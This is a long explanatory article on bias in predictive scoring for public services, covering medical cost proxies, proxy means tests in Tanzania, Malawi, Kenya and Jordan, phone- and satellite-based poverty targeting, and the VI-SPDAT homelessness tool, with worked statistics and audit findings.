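Using cost as a stand-in for need has since become the standard example of label bias in medicine. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, mentions it when describing proxy labels and recommends that people who document datasets flag any label at high risk of bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a statistical test for choosing between labels, based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. High-risk Black and white patients differed on this test when high risk was defined by predicted cost, but not when it was defined by predicted chronic conditions.

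Some health systems now predict outcomes other than cost, but this doesn't remove every gap between groups. A model at UC Davis Health in California predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared its predictions with what happened to 114,311 patients. The model underestimated the risk of hospitalisation for Black, Hispanic and Asian American patients relative to white patients, and for people in poorer neighbourhoods. This is unequal prediction error rather than label bias, because the model was wrong about the outcome it was trained to predict.

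Switching to chronic conditions has a different weakness. A hospital counts only the conditions that its doctors have diagnosed, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor can look healthy. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) measured how much diagnoses miss using UK Biobank, a British research study that tested the blood of everyone who enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes. The share without a record was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia.

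Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a blood test. Some models learned from recorded diagnoses and others from the study's own blood tests, using the same predictors. When each model picked 10% of people to test, those trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases than those trained on blood tests, depending on the disease.

For diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses found 32% of unrecorded cases among non-white participants, while the model trained on blood tests found 89%. Among white participants, the two models found the same share.

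The model trained on blood tests reached 89% by picking 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, while the other model picked 26%. Only about 3% of the non-white people it picked had blood sugar in the diabetic range, barely more than the 2.6% among all non-white participants without a diagnosis. It had mostly learned that the group had a higher rate of undiagnosed diabetes, and did little to identify which members had it. The blood test may also read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, which would make it a slightly biased label too.

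The bias was reversed for anaemia. Among participants with anaemia, 57% of non-white people already had a record of it, compared with 36% of white people. The figures were 45% in the most deprived fifth of areas and 34% in the least deprived fifth. Differences in severity didn't explain why doctors later recognised anaemia more often in these groups, and Jeong and colleagues could not establish the cause. A developer therefore can't correct a label by assuming that doctors always under-diagnose disadvantaged groups.

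Testing against later records can also make the wrong model look best, as it did with cost. One of the anaemia models learned to predict who would receive a diagnosis within five years. It ranked first of four when scored against later diagnoses, but last when scored against the blood tests.

### Survey answers as a stand-in for consumption

Proxy means tests usually take their label from a household survey in which one person recalls what everyone in the household consumed. An experiment in Tanzania in 2007 and 2008 helps show how reliable this label is. It randomly assigned about 4,000 households to eight versions of a consumption survey, five that asked people to recall what they had consumed and three that had them keep a diary for 14 days. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference in reported consumption came from the survey method.

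The surveys recorded 44% of households as poor when they relied on recall, and 37% when they used diaries. Recall surveys tend to miss some consumption, and here they missed more in large households, probably because the person answering doesn't know everything the others ate or bought. The poverty rates from the two methods differed by about 3 percentage points among households of up to five people, and by at least 8 points among larger ones.

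Most assessments of proxy means tests assume that survey data are unbiased. Gazeaud (2020) was an exception and used this experiment to study errors in the label. Dietrich and colleagues used the same predictors to study who would lose out. They trained one model on the recall households and another on the diary households, then tested both on the same group of diary households. The recall model classified 53% of them as poor and the diary model 39%, although the two were about equally accurate, at 70% and 72%.

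To compare the consequences, Dietrich and colleagues simulated a programme with a fixed budget, equal to one unit of money for every household that was really poor. The programme divided it equally among the households that the model classified as poor. A unit received by a household with consumption y had the welfare weight

(z / y)^ρ,

where z is the poverty line. At ρ = 1, for example, money counts twice as much for a household at half the poverty line as for one at the line. The welfare loss is how far the result falls short of a programme that pays every poor household and nobody else.

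The recall model's welfare loss was up to 5 percentage points higher than the diary model's, and this difference made up nearly 30% of the recall model's total loss. The share rose to almost half when the comparison used only the most closely supervised diaries. An agency with only recall data would not see this part of the loss, because it would also test the model on recall data.

The hidden loss fell mostly on smaller households, at about 8 points compared with less than 3 points for larger ones.

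A group can lose out on aid because another group's consumption is under-reported. Suppose a household of three and a household of eight each consume $40 a head per month, but the person answering for the small household forgets $1 a head and the person answering for the large one forgets $6. Their labels are then $39 and $34. A model trained on many such answers will underestimate the consumption of large households and rank the household of eight as needier than an equally poor household of three. If the programme has a limited number of places, the small household is more likely to miss out.

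The simulated programme paid everyone the model classified as poor, and small households also lost money because the same budget was split among more households. The recall model added many households that were not poor, and a disproportionate share of these were large. Paying 53 households in every hundred instead of 39 cuts each payment by about a quarter.

The equivalence scale affects the size of this bias. When Dietrich and colleagues divided consumption by the square root of household size instead of the number of members, recall error accounted for 80% of the welfare loss among smaller households. They also compared urban with rural households and older with younger household heads, but the difference between small and large households was the clearest. These results all assume the diaries are accurate. If people leave things out of their diaries too, the true loss could be larger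 or smaller.

### Labels from the wrong season

The problem in Malawi was that poverty changes with the season. A year-long survey of 11,280 households, begun in 2004, recorded 61% of households as poor in the harvest season and 69% in the lean season, when food stocks run low. The poverty rate rose by about 11 percentage points among smaller households and by 7 among larger ones.

Dietrich and colleagues trained one model on lean-season data and another on harvest-season data, then tested both on harvest-season households. The lean-season model classified too many households as poor and was slightly less accurate, at 77% against 80%. At ρ = 0.7, its welfare loss was almost 5 points greater, with the larger share falling on smaller households. Switching models changed the classification of 16% of smaller households and 5% of larger ones.

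An agency that wants to prevent hunger in the lean months could reasonably train and test its model on those months instead of the harvest season. The results show that a model built on one season performs worse in the other, and that this drop in performance harms small households more.

In the Malawi data, the more accurate of two models produced the larger welfare loss. Dietrich and colleagues compared a linear regression with gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. Gradient boosting explained 62% of the variation in consumption, against 58% for the regression, and was slightly better at telling poor households from the rest.

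Most of this difference came from the size of the payments. It largely disappeared when the researchers gave transfers to a fixed share of households instead of to everyone classified as poor. The result is therefore weak evidence that a more accurate model ranks poor people worse, and better evidence that accuracy doesn't account for how many people share the money, which matters to poor people.

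Outsiders can rarely check for these problems. Dietrich and colleagues found ten public cash transfer programmes in East Africa that used a proxy means test. Half published information about their method, and only one published all the weights in its formula.

### When more predictors make the ranking worse

Developers often add predictors to improve a score, reasoning that a model can ignore any that don't help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding predictors can make the score worse when the label is biased.

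In the hospital example, suppose two patients each ran up $6,000 in bills last year. One lives nearby and had two conditions, which cost $3,000 each. The other lives far away and had three, which cost $2,000 each. Conditions come and go, so suppose each patient's expected number of conditions next year is halfway between last year's number and an average of two. The nearby patient can then expect 2 conditions and a bill of $6,000, and the distant patient 2.5 conditions and a bill of $5,000.

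A model that uses only past bills gives both patients the same score. Adding distance from the hospital makes its cost predictions more accurate, but it also puts the healthier patient first.

The general result follows from a short calculation. Let S be the prediction from the existing predictors, and let M be the adjustment that the model makes when it also has the new one. Among people with the same existing predictors, M averages zero, so the change in squared error, measured against true need N, is

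E[(S + M − N)²] − E[(S − N)²] = E[M²] − 2E[M·N].

The new predictor reduces the error only if E[M·N] is more than half of E[M²], so the adjustment has to follow need closely enough. If the adjustment is unrelated to need, or moves against it, the error grows. When the label differs from need only by random noise unrelated to the predictors, E[M·N] equals E[M²], and extra predictors never increase the error. The usual advice to include every predictor is therefore sound when labels are only noisy, but following it can increase the error when they are biased.

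Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which imitate the hospital's records without exposing real patients. They trained two models to predict cost, one using all 150 available predictors and the other using 128 that described the patient's current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

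The smaller model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size tested, and it also enrolled more Black patients. It left out race, among other predictors. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so a model trained on cost can use race to lower their scores.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues left out predictors that they had reason to think reflected spending more than illness, so their work doesn't show that shorter lists of predictors are better in general. Data on the label alone can't confirm such a judgement about a predictor, because it depends on how the predictor relates to need. Someone has to assume what that relationship is or measure need directly in a sample of people.

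The same kind of predictor can also be harmful with one label and useful with another. When Jeong and colleagues removed information about people's past use of health care, the gap between their two kinds of model narrowed, mainly because the models trained on blood tests then found fewer cases.

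## Prediction errors that fall hardest on some of the poor

A model can predict need badly even when the measure of need is sound and the survey records it correctly. Proxy means tests give most poor households scores that are too high and most rich households scores that are too low, and they miss some kinds of poor household far more often than others.

### Why scores crowd towards the average

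Developers usually fit a proxy means test by linear regression:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ + e

Here y is the logarithm of a household's consumption per person, each x is a visible trait such as roofing, each b is the weight on that trait, and e is the part of y that the traits don't explain. Taking logarithms keeps a few very rich households from dominating the results. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. A household's score, ŷ, is the right-hand side without e.

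The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of the variation in y that the scores reproduce, or Var(ŷ) / Var(y). Least squares leaves the errors uncorrelated with the scores, so Cov(ŷ, y) equals Var(ŷ), and a line predicting the score from true consumption has a slope of Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = R². If scores and true values are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and a straight line relates them on average), households whose true value is y have an average score of

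E[ŷ | y] = μ + R²(y − μ),

where μ is the mean over all households. The score lies only R² times as far from the mean as the truth does.

If a score has an R² of 0.46, a household whose log consumption is one unit below the mean gets a score 0.46 units below the mean on average. This overestimates its consumption by 0.54 log units, or about 72% (e^0.54 ≈ 1.72). If the middle household consumes $100, this one consumes $37 and typically gets a score of $63. A household one log unit above the mean consumes $272 and typically gets a score of $158.

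The same model can pass a reasonable accuracy test. Typical consumption among households that score $63 is $63, because the group includes richer households scored too low as well as poorer ones scored too high. An agency that groups households by score will find nothing wrong, just as the hospital's cost predictions looked right at every score. The overestimates appear only when someone starts with the poor households and checks their scores.

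The crowding of scores towards the average matters most when an agency compares them with a fixed line. With an R² of 0.46, the scores have only 68% of the spread of true consumption. If a tenth of households live below some line, only about 3% of scores fall below it. The test must miss at least 70% of the poorest tenth, even if every household it selects belongs to that tenth. An agency that instead funds the lowest tenth of scores, whatever their dollar value, will at least fill all its places, and pulling every score towards one common average doesn't change which households it picks.

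In *A poor means test?*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018) examined several versions of the method in nine African countries. Methods that concentrate on the poor generally did better than the standard regression. One of these, quantile regression, predicts a chosen percentile of consumption instead of the average. To predict the 20th percentile, for example, the fitting procedure counts an overestimate four times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. This lowers the scores, so more poor households fall below a fixed line, along with more households that are not poor.

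### When signs of comfort mislead

Scores don't all move towards the same average, because a household's traits determine which average it resembles. Suppose the typical household with electricity consumes $150 a head and the typical household without it consumes $80. Two households each consume $50, and only one has electricity. If the other traits explain 40% of the variation within each group, the earlier formula applies with the group's own mean and fit:

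E[ŷ | y, g] = μ_g + R_g²(y − μ_g).

Of two equally poor households, the one with electricity typically scores $97 and the one without $66. Ranking households by score doesn't solve this, because the one with electricity is placed further back in the queue.

The average error can still be zero in both groups. When a least-squares regression includes a trait such as electricity, the errors sum to zero among the surveyed households with electricity and among those without it. Otherwise, changing the weight on electricity would reduce the squared error. Within each group, overestimates for the poor cancel underestimates for the rich.

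Exclusion errors can be far apart at the same time. Put the poverty line at $60 and let log consumption have a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group:

| | With electricity | Without electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in log consumption | 0 | 0 |
| Households that are poor | 6.3% | 31.6% |
| Households that score as poor | 0.8% | 22.4% |
| Lowest possible exclusion error | 87% | 29% |

An auditor who compared only average errors would call this model unbiased between the groups.

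Any trait that usually goes with comfort can also lead a score to miss poor people who have it. A retired teacher whose savings have run out still has a degree, and a widow may still live in the concrete house her husband built. Electricity does make poverty less likely, and it would be strange for the model to ignore this. When poverty rates differ between groups, any imperfect score will fail some test of fairness. But this is little help to a poor household that the agency turns away because similar households are comfortable.

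A group can also lose places because its traits predict consumption less accurately. Suppose town and country had the same average consumption and the same spread, but the score's R² was 0.66 in town and 0.46 in the country. If a tenth of each group were below the poverty line, 5.7% of town households and 2.9% of country households would score as poor. The countryside would get about half as many places as the town, even though its average error would again be zero.

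More accurate models make these gaps smaller. If the other traits explained 60% of the variation within each group instead of 40%, the two households consuming $50 would score $78 and $60, so the gap would fall from about $30 to $17. Noriega Campero (2019), in *Human and artificial intelligence in decision systems for social development*, found that using machine learning for poverty targeting in two Latin American countries could extend coverage by nearly a million people without a bigger budget. But both the existing rules and the new models produced disparities between subgroups.

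### Kenya's health insurance premiums

Kenya uses a proxy means test to set health insurance contributions. Its Social Health Authority, which replaced the national insurance fund, charges households in the informal economy 2.75% of their income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. About 83% of workers are informal and have no reliable income records, so the authority predicts what they earn and charges households more if it overestimates their income.

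Because there is no queue, the authority can't use rankings to get around the crowding of predicted incomes toward the mean. With an R² of 0.46 and a legally flat rate, a household one log unit below the mean would typically pay 4.7% of its income, about three times the 1.6% share that a household one log unit above the mean would pay.

In May 2026, reporters from Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian published an audit of the system. Africa Uncensored had asked for the model's details in August 2025 and complained to Kenya's Ombudsman when the authority did not respond. In November the authority disclosed the formula, the 43 variables and the source of the training data under the Ombudsman's order, but not the weights.

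Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya* describes how the team rebuilt the model:

1. They obtained the 2021 Kenya Continuous Household Survey, which covers about 17,000 households, and matched the 43 variables to its questions. These include the sex of the household head, the roofing material, the source of drinking water and whether the household owns a bicycle.
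2. They divided the survey into urban and rural households, because the authority uses a separate set of weights for each.
3. They fitted an ordinary least squares regression to the logarithm of consumption per head, using 80% of the households in each set.
4. They compared predicted with recorded consumption for the remaining 20%.

The R² was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones, close to the figures in a working paper co-written by a researcher who had helped with the system's early development. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) adds that academics at the universities of Kent, Georgetown and Delft reviewed the reconstruction.

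As expected, the model overpredicted consumption for 80% of the poorest households and underpredicted it for more than 60% of the wealthiest. It predicted consumption correctly for 16% of the poorest. It misclassified 39% of households in the poorest 40% as better off, and more than half of those in the poorest 25%. Random guessing would have misclassified 60% and 75%, so the model detects poverty, but far from reliably.

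An elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County told the survey's interviewers that they sometimes skipped meals because they had too little food. Their covered toilet, their radio and the husband's year of vocational school all raised their predicted income, and under the model they would pay more than 2.5 times the correct premium. The model also predicted nearly twice the true income for a young farmhand in Meru County. She rents a home with wooden walls and electricity, finished high school, and usually walks four kilometres to work.

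### Which poor households the Kenyan model missed

Lighthouse Reports compared exclusion errors between groups, using the official poverty line. Poor households were more likely to be misclassified as non-poor if they had electricity, if the head had completed secondary school, or if they lived in a more affluent county. Households with a larger share of women were less often poor than those with a larger share of men, but when they were poor, the model was more likely to miss them.

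In each case, as in the electricity example, the model more often missed poor people in the group with less poverty. Poor people in disadvantaged counties were more likely to be classified correctly. The harm therefore falls on poor members of groups that are better off on average, whom an analysis of disadvantaged groups could easily overlook.

To separate the traits, the reporters also ran a regression of exclusion on consumption and all the model's variables. Some of the results of such a regression follow automatically from the model's weights. If a phone adds to predicted income, a poor household with a phone must be at least as likely to be excluded as an otherwise identical household without one. The useful information is which traits have large weights and which people have them.

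Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) applies the model's weights to a hypothetical farming family. A phone adds 2,970 shillings to the family's predicted monthly income, electricity adds 2,139 and schooling adds 1,667. The family earns 11,000 shillings a month, but the model predicts 18,500. Because the premium is 2.75% of predicted income, the family pays about 509 shillings a month instead of 303.

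There is a possible justification in the case of schooling. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the prediction could be read as a household's earning potential, which a diploma may raise even when current income is low. Earning potential might be a reasonable basis for a student loan, but it is a poor one for a monthly health premium, which people must pay from the money they have now.

### What the designers and consultants knew

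The designers knew that the formula would misjudge both rich and poor households and had to decide which errors to reduce. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told Africa Uncensored that the government chose to assess wealthy households correctly, even though this meant overcharging more poor ones. He argued that a rich person who pays too little will never report it, while a poor person who pays too much can appeal.

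The argument is sound only if appeals work and poor people use them. Florence Atieno, who lives in the Nairobi neighbourhood of Huruma and struggled to pay while pregnant, used the automated appeal line and was refused without a reason. Her case doesn't show how often appeals fail, but the plan leaves the work of correcting errors to the people with the least time and money for it.

IDinsight, a consultancy the authority hired to evaluate the model, reported just before the launch in October 2024 that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The consultants said that the survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and that later economic shocks had made it out of date. They thought the authority was highly likely to miscalculate contributions without new training data.

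No new national data were available, so IDinsight proposed changes to the model. The new version would first sort households into low, middle and high income, then use a separate model to place each in a narrower band. Fixed rules would override some predictions, for example by moving any household whose head was retired or out of work into the 5,000–10,000 shilling band. IDinsight estimated that predictions for low-income households would improve by 7%, but did not guarantee any overall improvement.

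When the reporters built this version, it did worse than the original model. It put 47% in the correct final band, compared with 54% for the original, and overcharged a larger share of low-income households. These results don't strictly contradict IDinsight's, because IDinsight used its own survey and the reporters used the 2021 one. It is unclear whether the authority ever adopted the changes. In November 2025 it described the original model as the one in use.

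### How far the audit can be trusted, and the authority's reply

The audit tested a reconstruction of the system, so the real system's error rates could differ. The authority may have cleaned the data, filled in missing values or adjusted the predictions in ways it did not disclose. Real applicants also answer an online form, where they may misreport what they own, although the authority says it tries to take answers from government databases where it can. The audit did not compare the model with other ways of setting premiums.

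Survey errors also make the model's overestimates look larger than they are. Some households appear at the bottom only because the interviewer missed part of their consumption, a label error of the kind that Dietrich and colleagues studied. The general pattern is much more certain than the exact percentages, because it follows from how regression works.

The authority defended the system in a statement that month, arguing mainly that the old fund was worse, Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. Informal workers who joined the old fund paid a flat fee of 500 shillings, which the authority puts at up to 5% of income for some, while high earners paid as little as 0.17%.

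The arithmetic partly supports this. At an R² of 0.46, the household one log unit below the mean pays about 2.9 times as large a share of its income as the household one unit above. Under a flat fee, it would pay 7.4 times as large a share. A fee based on a poor prediction of income can therefore still be fairer than a flat fee, though it does not deliver the proportional rate that the law promises. The comparison also leaves out that informal workers could choose whether to join the old fund but must join the new one.

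Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, also reports the authority's figures on premiums. It assesses 45% of informal households at 300 to 500 shillings a month, 47% at 501 to 850, and only 0.4% at more than 3,500. The authority takes this as proof that the model favours low-income households, but the figures are the model's own output, so they can't show whether the right households are in each band. A model whose predictions cluster too closely around the average would also produce very few high premiums. A premium of 501 to 850 shillings implies a predicted household income of roughly 18,200 to 30,900 shillings, which is a serious overestimate for a household living on half as much.

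A community health volunteer in eastern Nairobi told Africa Uncensored that most of the people she registers get a premium of 650 shillings, which can be a tenth or more of income for those below the poverty line. Some of this burden comes from the minimum premium, which exceeds 2.75% of income for any household earning less than about 10,900 shillings. A household that earns 5,000 shillings pays 6% even if the model predicts its income exactly.

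The authority says that the state pays the whole premium for the very poorest households, and that it finds them using data from the social protection department. This depends on another selection process, which has had problems. *Poverty is a social issue not a mathematical problem*, a study of Kenya's health subsidy programme, found gaps in national data, selection methods that varied by county, and exclusion errors. Its interviewees also worried that the authority's proxy means test would exclude poor people and fail to reflect how communities define poverty.

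About 5 million of the more than 20 million people registered pay regularly. This figure doesn't show how many of the others were billed too much, but people without cover risk being turned away by clinics.

### Jordan's cash transfers

Jordan's Takaful programme gives poor families between 40 and 136 dinars a month ($56 to $192) and reached 120,000 households in 2022. The National Aid Fund, which runs it, first removes applicants who don't meet basic conditions. It then ranks the rest using 57 indicators and pays those ranked poorest until the money runs out.

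Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews, 36 of them with people or families who had applied to Takaful. The interviews can show why a trait that usually indicates comfort might mean something else in a particular household, but they can't establish an error rate. The fund did not disclose its full list of indicators or their weights.

Cars are one example. A car more than five years old lowers a family's chance of support, and a newer one rules the family out. Mariam, who lives in one of Jordan's poorest villages, said her family used its car to carry water and sometimes couldn't afford the diesel. The family received transfers in 2021 and lost them in 2022. She blamed the car, though nobody outside the fund can check whether she was right.

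Higher water and electricity use may also make a household look better off. The Intercept's *Algorithm Used in Jordanian World Bank Aid Program Stiffs the Poorest* notes one of the report's objections, that a high bill can result from poverty. Almost three-quarters of the low- to middle-income households in a 2020 study of Amman lived in poorly insulated flats, which cost more to heat, and other households can't afford to replace old appliances.

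The fund's treatment of income also biases its income figures upward. According to Human Rights Watch, the fund uses the income an applicant reports only if it is higher than the predicted figure, so an accurate report can correct an underestimate but not an overestimate. If a man earns 250 dinars and reports it, the fund uses 250 when the model predicts 200, but 300 when the model predicts 300.

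The fund also lets applicants declare expenses only about 20% above their declared income, because many had claimed high expenses and no income. Abdelhameed, who works in a coffee shop in Amman, earns 250 dinars a month and has rent and other costs of 460. He covers the difference partly with help from his siblings abroad. The form accepted his application only after he lowered his declared expenses to match his income, which removed the evidence that he didn't earn enough to cover his costs.

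The rule for household size disadvantages Jordanian women with foreign husbands. Larger households count as more vulnerable, but the formula includes only Jordanian citizens, and Jordanian women, unlike men, can't pass on their citizenship to their spouses and children. A woman with a foreign husband and three children who hold his nationality therefore counts as a household of one instead of five, which gives her a lower place in the queue or a smaller payment. More training data would not fix this, because the problem comes from the rule itself rather than from statistical error.

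The World Bank, which finances the programme, replied that Takaful is among the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty programmes in Jordan, and that it was working with the fund to refine the formula. The fund said that its indicators measure several dimensions of poverty and that no single indicator excludes a household, but it acknowledged exceptions for newer cars and for businesses worth 3,000 dinars or more.

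These replies mostly concern the programme's overall performance, while the complaints concern particular groups, so both could be right. A programme can direct most of its money to poor people and still regularly miss poor families who need a car. Sikandra Kurdi works at IFPRI, a food policy institute that the World Bank hired to assess some of its programmes. Kurdi defends proxy means tests as a fair method once a country accepts that it can't cover everybody. Human Rights Watch rejects that premise and wants benefits for everyone in broad categories, such as children and old people. Even if a country can't cover everybody, the method is fair only if its errors are spread fairly among the poor, and nobody can check that while the weights and error rates are secret.

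### Scores from phones and satellites

Visiting every household is slow and expensive, so some programmes predict poverty from data that already exist. Researchers survey a sample of people, match their consumption to patterns in mobile phone records or satellite images, and apply the resulting model to everyone else. The same mathematics of crowding applies when a model uses these patterns instead of roofs and radios.

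During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's emergency cash programme, Novissi, used satellite data to find the poorest regions and phone data to find the poorest mobile subscribers in them, and paid out millions of dollars. Its evaluators compared this approach with alternatives on exclusion errors, total welfare and measures of fairness between groups.

A fairness check on phone scores has to include people who have no score. If women, old people or the very poor are less likely to have a phone in their own name, comparing errors among subscribers will miss the largest source of exclusion. Shared phones cause a related problem, because one record describes several people. A poor trader who calls suppliers all day may also have a phone record that looks like that of someone much richer.

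Towns and villages look so different in satellite images that a poverty map based on them can seem accurate just because it separates the two. Suppose half of a country's households live in towns, where log consumption averages one unit more than in the countryside, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.5. A map that gives every town household the town average and every rural household the rural average has an R² of 0.50. That is better than the Kenyan model's fit in rural areas, yet the map contains no information about who is poor within either group. A programme that funded the half of households with the lowest scores would miss every poor household in town. Researchers therefore need to report how well a poverty map works within towns and within the countryside, as well as nationally.

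*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) used data from Bangladesh and Togo to compare phone-based scores with proxy means tests and nominations by community members. Proxy means tests were the most accurate, but phone data cost much less to use, so they could be the better choice when the aid budget was small relative to the number of households to screen.

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* describes how researchers in the Bangladeshi programme used surveys of 5,000 households and phone records from all the major operators to choose 22,000 of about 106,000 listed households for transfers of $300 each. Visiting every listed household would cost about $1.4 million at the typical $13 per scorecard, compared with $6.6 million in transfers. If there were money for only 2,200 transfers, the visits would cost about twice as much as the aid.

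A cheaper score can help poor people as a whole, because the savings pay for more transfers. But the extra transfers may not go to the people the score misses. If a programme switches to phone data and funds 1,000 more households, a poor widow without a phone is worse off, because she had a chance of a transfer when an enumerator came to her door.

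## Vulnerability scores in homeless services

Homeless services in the United States have mostly scored people through interviews rather than phone records, which an agency can use without speaking to them. An interviewer asks about illness, drugs, jail and violence, and a scoring rule turns the answers into a number. People who don't disclose these problems get a lower score and are less likely to get housing.

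Since 2012, the federal housing department (HUD) has required local areas to run a shared assessment system for homeless people, according to its *Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System*. Many areas chose the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire that Community Solutions and the consultancy OrgCode released in 2014.

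### From answers to points

The version for single adults has 35 questions about housing history, risks, daily life and health. The questions fall into groups, and a group is usually worth one point however many of its questions apply. Someone who usually sleeps anywhere other than a shelter or similar programme gets a point. So does someone who skips prescribed medicine or sells it, but doing both still earns only one. The total runs from 0 to 17, and each range comes with a recommendation:

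| Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | No housing help |
| 4–7 | Rapid re-housing, which is short-term help with rent |
| 8–17 | Permanent supportive housing, which is a subsidised home with social services |

There are far fewer homes than people who score 8. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that Los Angeles had more than 75,000 homeless people in 2024 and 22,266 permanent units, most of them occupied. The city therefore used the score to queue people, highest first. OrgCode had intended the questionnaire as a quick screen before a fuller assessment, and has repeatedly said it was not meant for matching people to housing.

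### The gap in scores

Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*, compared the scores of 18,793 single adults in and around Portland, Seattle and Roanoke, Virginia:

| Group | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 949 | 10.83 |
| White | 9,815 | 9.16 |
| More than one race | 833 | 9.01 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 392 | 8.66 |
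| Black | 6,431 | 8.39 |
| Asian | 373 | 8.07 |

People of colour as a group averaged 8.71, less than half a point below white people, although Native Americans scored high. Many people score close to 8, so even a small gap affects who qualifies. Among white clients, 63.4% scored at least 8, compared with 57.9% of people of colour, so people of colour were about 9% less likely to reach the threshold. Wilkey and colleagues reported 32%, but they inverted an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood.

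The gap widens when homes are so scarce that only people with the highest scores qualify. If scores followed a bell curve with the averages and spreads in this study, Black clients would be 11% less likely than white clients to score 8 or more, and 30% less likely to score 14 or more.

Families showed no significant racial difference at the threshold. Wilkey and colleagues suggest that families of colour may have had more children, but they lacked the data to check.

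To tell bias from a base-rate difference, researchers have to compare the score with other evidence. Earlier studies that Wilkey and colleagues review found problems with consistency when the same person took the test twice or different interviewers gave it. The score also correlated only very weakly with established scales for trauma, addiction and psychiatric symptoms.

A much larger test came from Los Angeles. USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) linked 71,747 assessments to two years of county records. The researchers and their community advisers counted a person as vulnerable if the records showed any of these events:

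- an emergency visit or stay at a county hospital, or a mental health crisis
- a jail booking or probation
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder
- death, as recorded by the medical examiner

The VI-SPDAT had an AUC of 0.54, which means there was a 54% chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event being predicted scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores would give 50%.

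To compare racial groups, the researchers took everyone who later had an adverse event and calculated

generalised false negative rate = E[1 − p | event],

where p is the risk that the tool predicted. The rate was 54% for white clients, 5.9 percentage points higher for Black clients and 3.2 points higher for Latino clients. Among people who later came to harm, the average predicted risk was therefore about 46% for white clients and 40% for Black clients.

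### Why white clients score higher

One explanation is that Black clients disclose less. People score higher on the questionnaire if they admit to things that could get them arrested or, they may fear, turned away. Some have reason to fear being turned away, because an assessor in Minnesota recalled that staff used to tell clients not to have any problems if they wanted a place in a programme. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, describe how past disrespect and broken promises make homeless people unwilling to answer intrusive questions. If Black clients have had more such experiences, or expect harsher consequences, they will admit to less.

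The questions may also fit some people's lives better than others. One point is for not taking prescribed medicine, so a person with an untreated illness may not score it because no doctor has prescribed them any. Another question asks whether family or friends caused the person's eviction, and a client with loyal relatives will say no despite being just as homeless. Part of the tool grew out of research on a mostly white, male group of long-term homeless people. In the three communities, white adults were more likely to qualify on eight of the 16 groups of questions that Wilkey and colleagues examined, and people of colour on three.

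Wilkey and colleagues also found that most of these groups of questions predicted a high total more strongly for white clients. This is weak evidence of bias, because each point adds the same amount to anyone's total, and the strength of the prediction depends partly on which other points people in each group tend to have.

The gap could also reflect a real difference in the harms the questionnaire counts. Black people are 9% of the population of Los Angeles and 30% of its homeless population. If discrimination and high rents push many otherwise healthy Black people into homelessness, the average Black client could be less ill than the average white client. A lower score would then be accurate, but someone could still object that the questionnaire gives too much weight to illness and too little to being excluded from housing.

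The data from Portland, Seattle and Roanoke can't separate these explanations because they include clients' answers and race but no independent measure of harm. In Los Angeles, Black and Latino clients generally scored lower even when they were more likely to have an adverse event later, which suggests that a real difference in vulnerability isn't the whole explanation. But the adverse-event data have their own label bias, because a jail booking reflects policing as well as vulnerability, and the data leave out visits to private hospitals.

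Even the Los Angeles comparison can't distinguish unequal disclosure from badly fitting questions, since both produce low scores for people who later come to harm. A more direct test would check answers against records of the same event. If Black clients with a recent hospital stay on file were more likely to deny having had one, unequal disclosure would be part of the problem. This test wouldn't work for abuse or drug use that was never officially recorded.

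### What Los Angeles changed

In December 2020 OrgCode told communities to phase out the VI-SPDAT. Researchers in Los Angeles built a replacement from its questions. A version designed only for accuracy reached an AUC of 0.64 but still favoured white clients. Adjusting it to reduce the racial gaps lowered the AUC to 0.60 and brought every gap below one percentage point. Among the 10% of people with the highest scores, 57% had an adverse event, compared with 49% under the VI-SPDAT.

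The algorithm needed only nine questions. Advisers, including people with experience of homelessness, asked for others they considered important. This brought the total to 19 and barely affected accuracy. The points depend on what the researchers chose to predict. Jail bookings count as adverse events, and being detained for more than 24 hours in the past six months earns five points, more than any other answer. This can raise the scores of people in heavily policed groups, whether or not they are otherwise more vulnerable.

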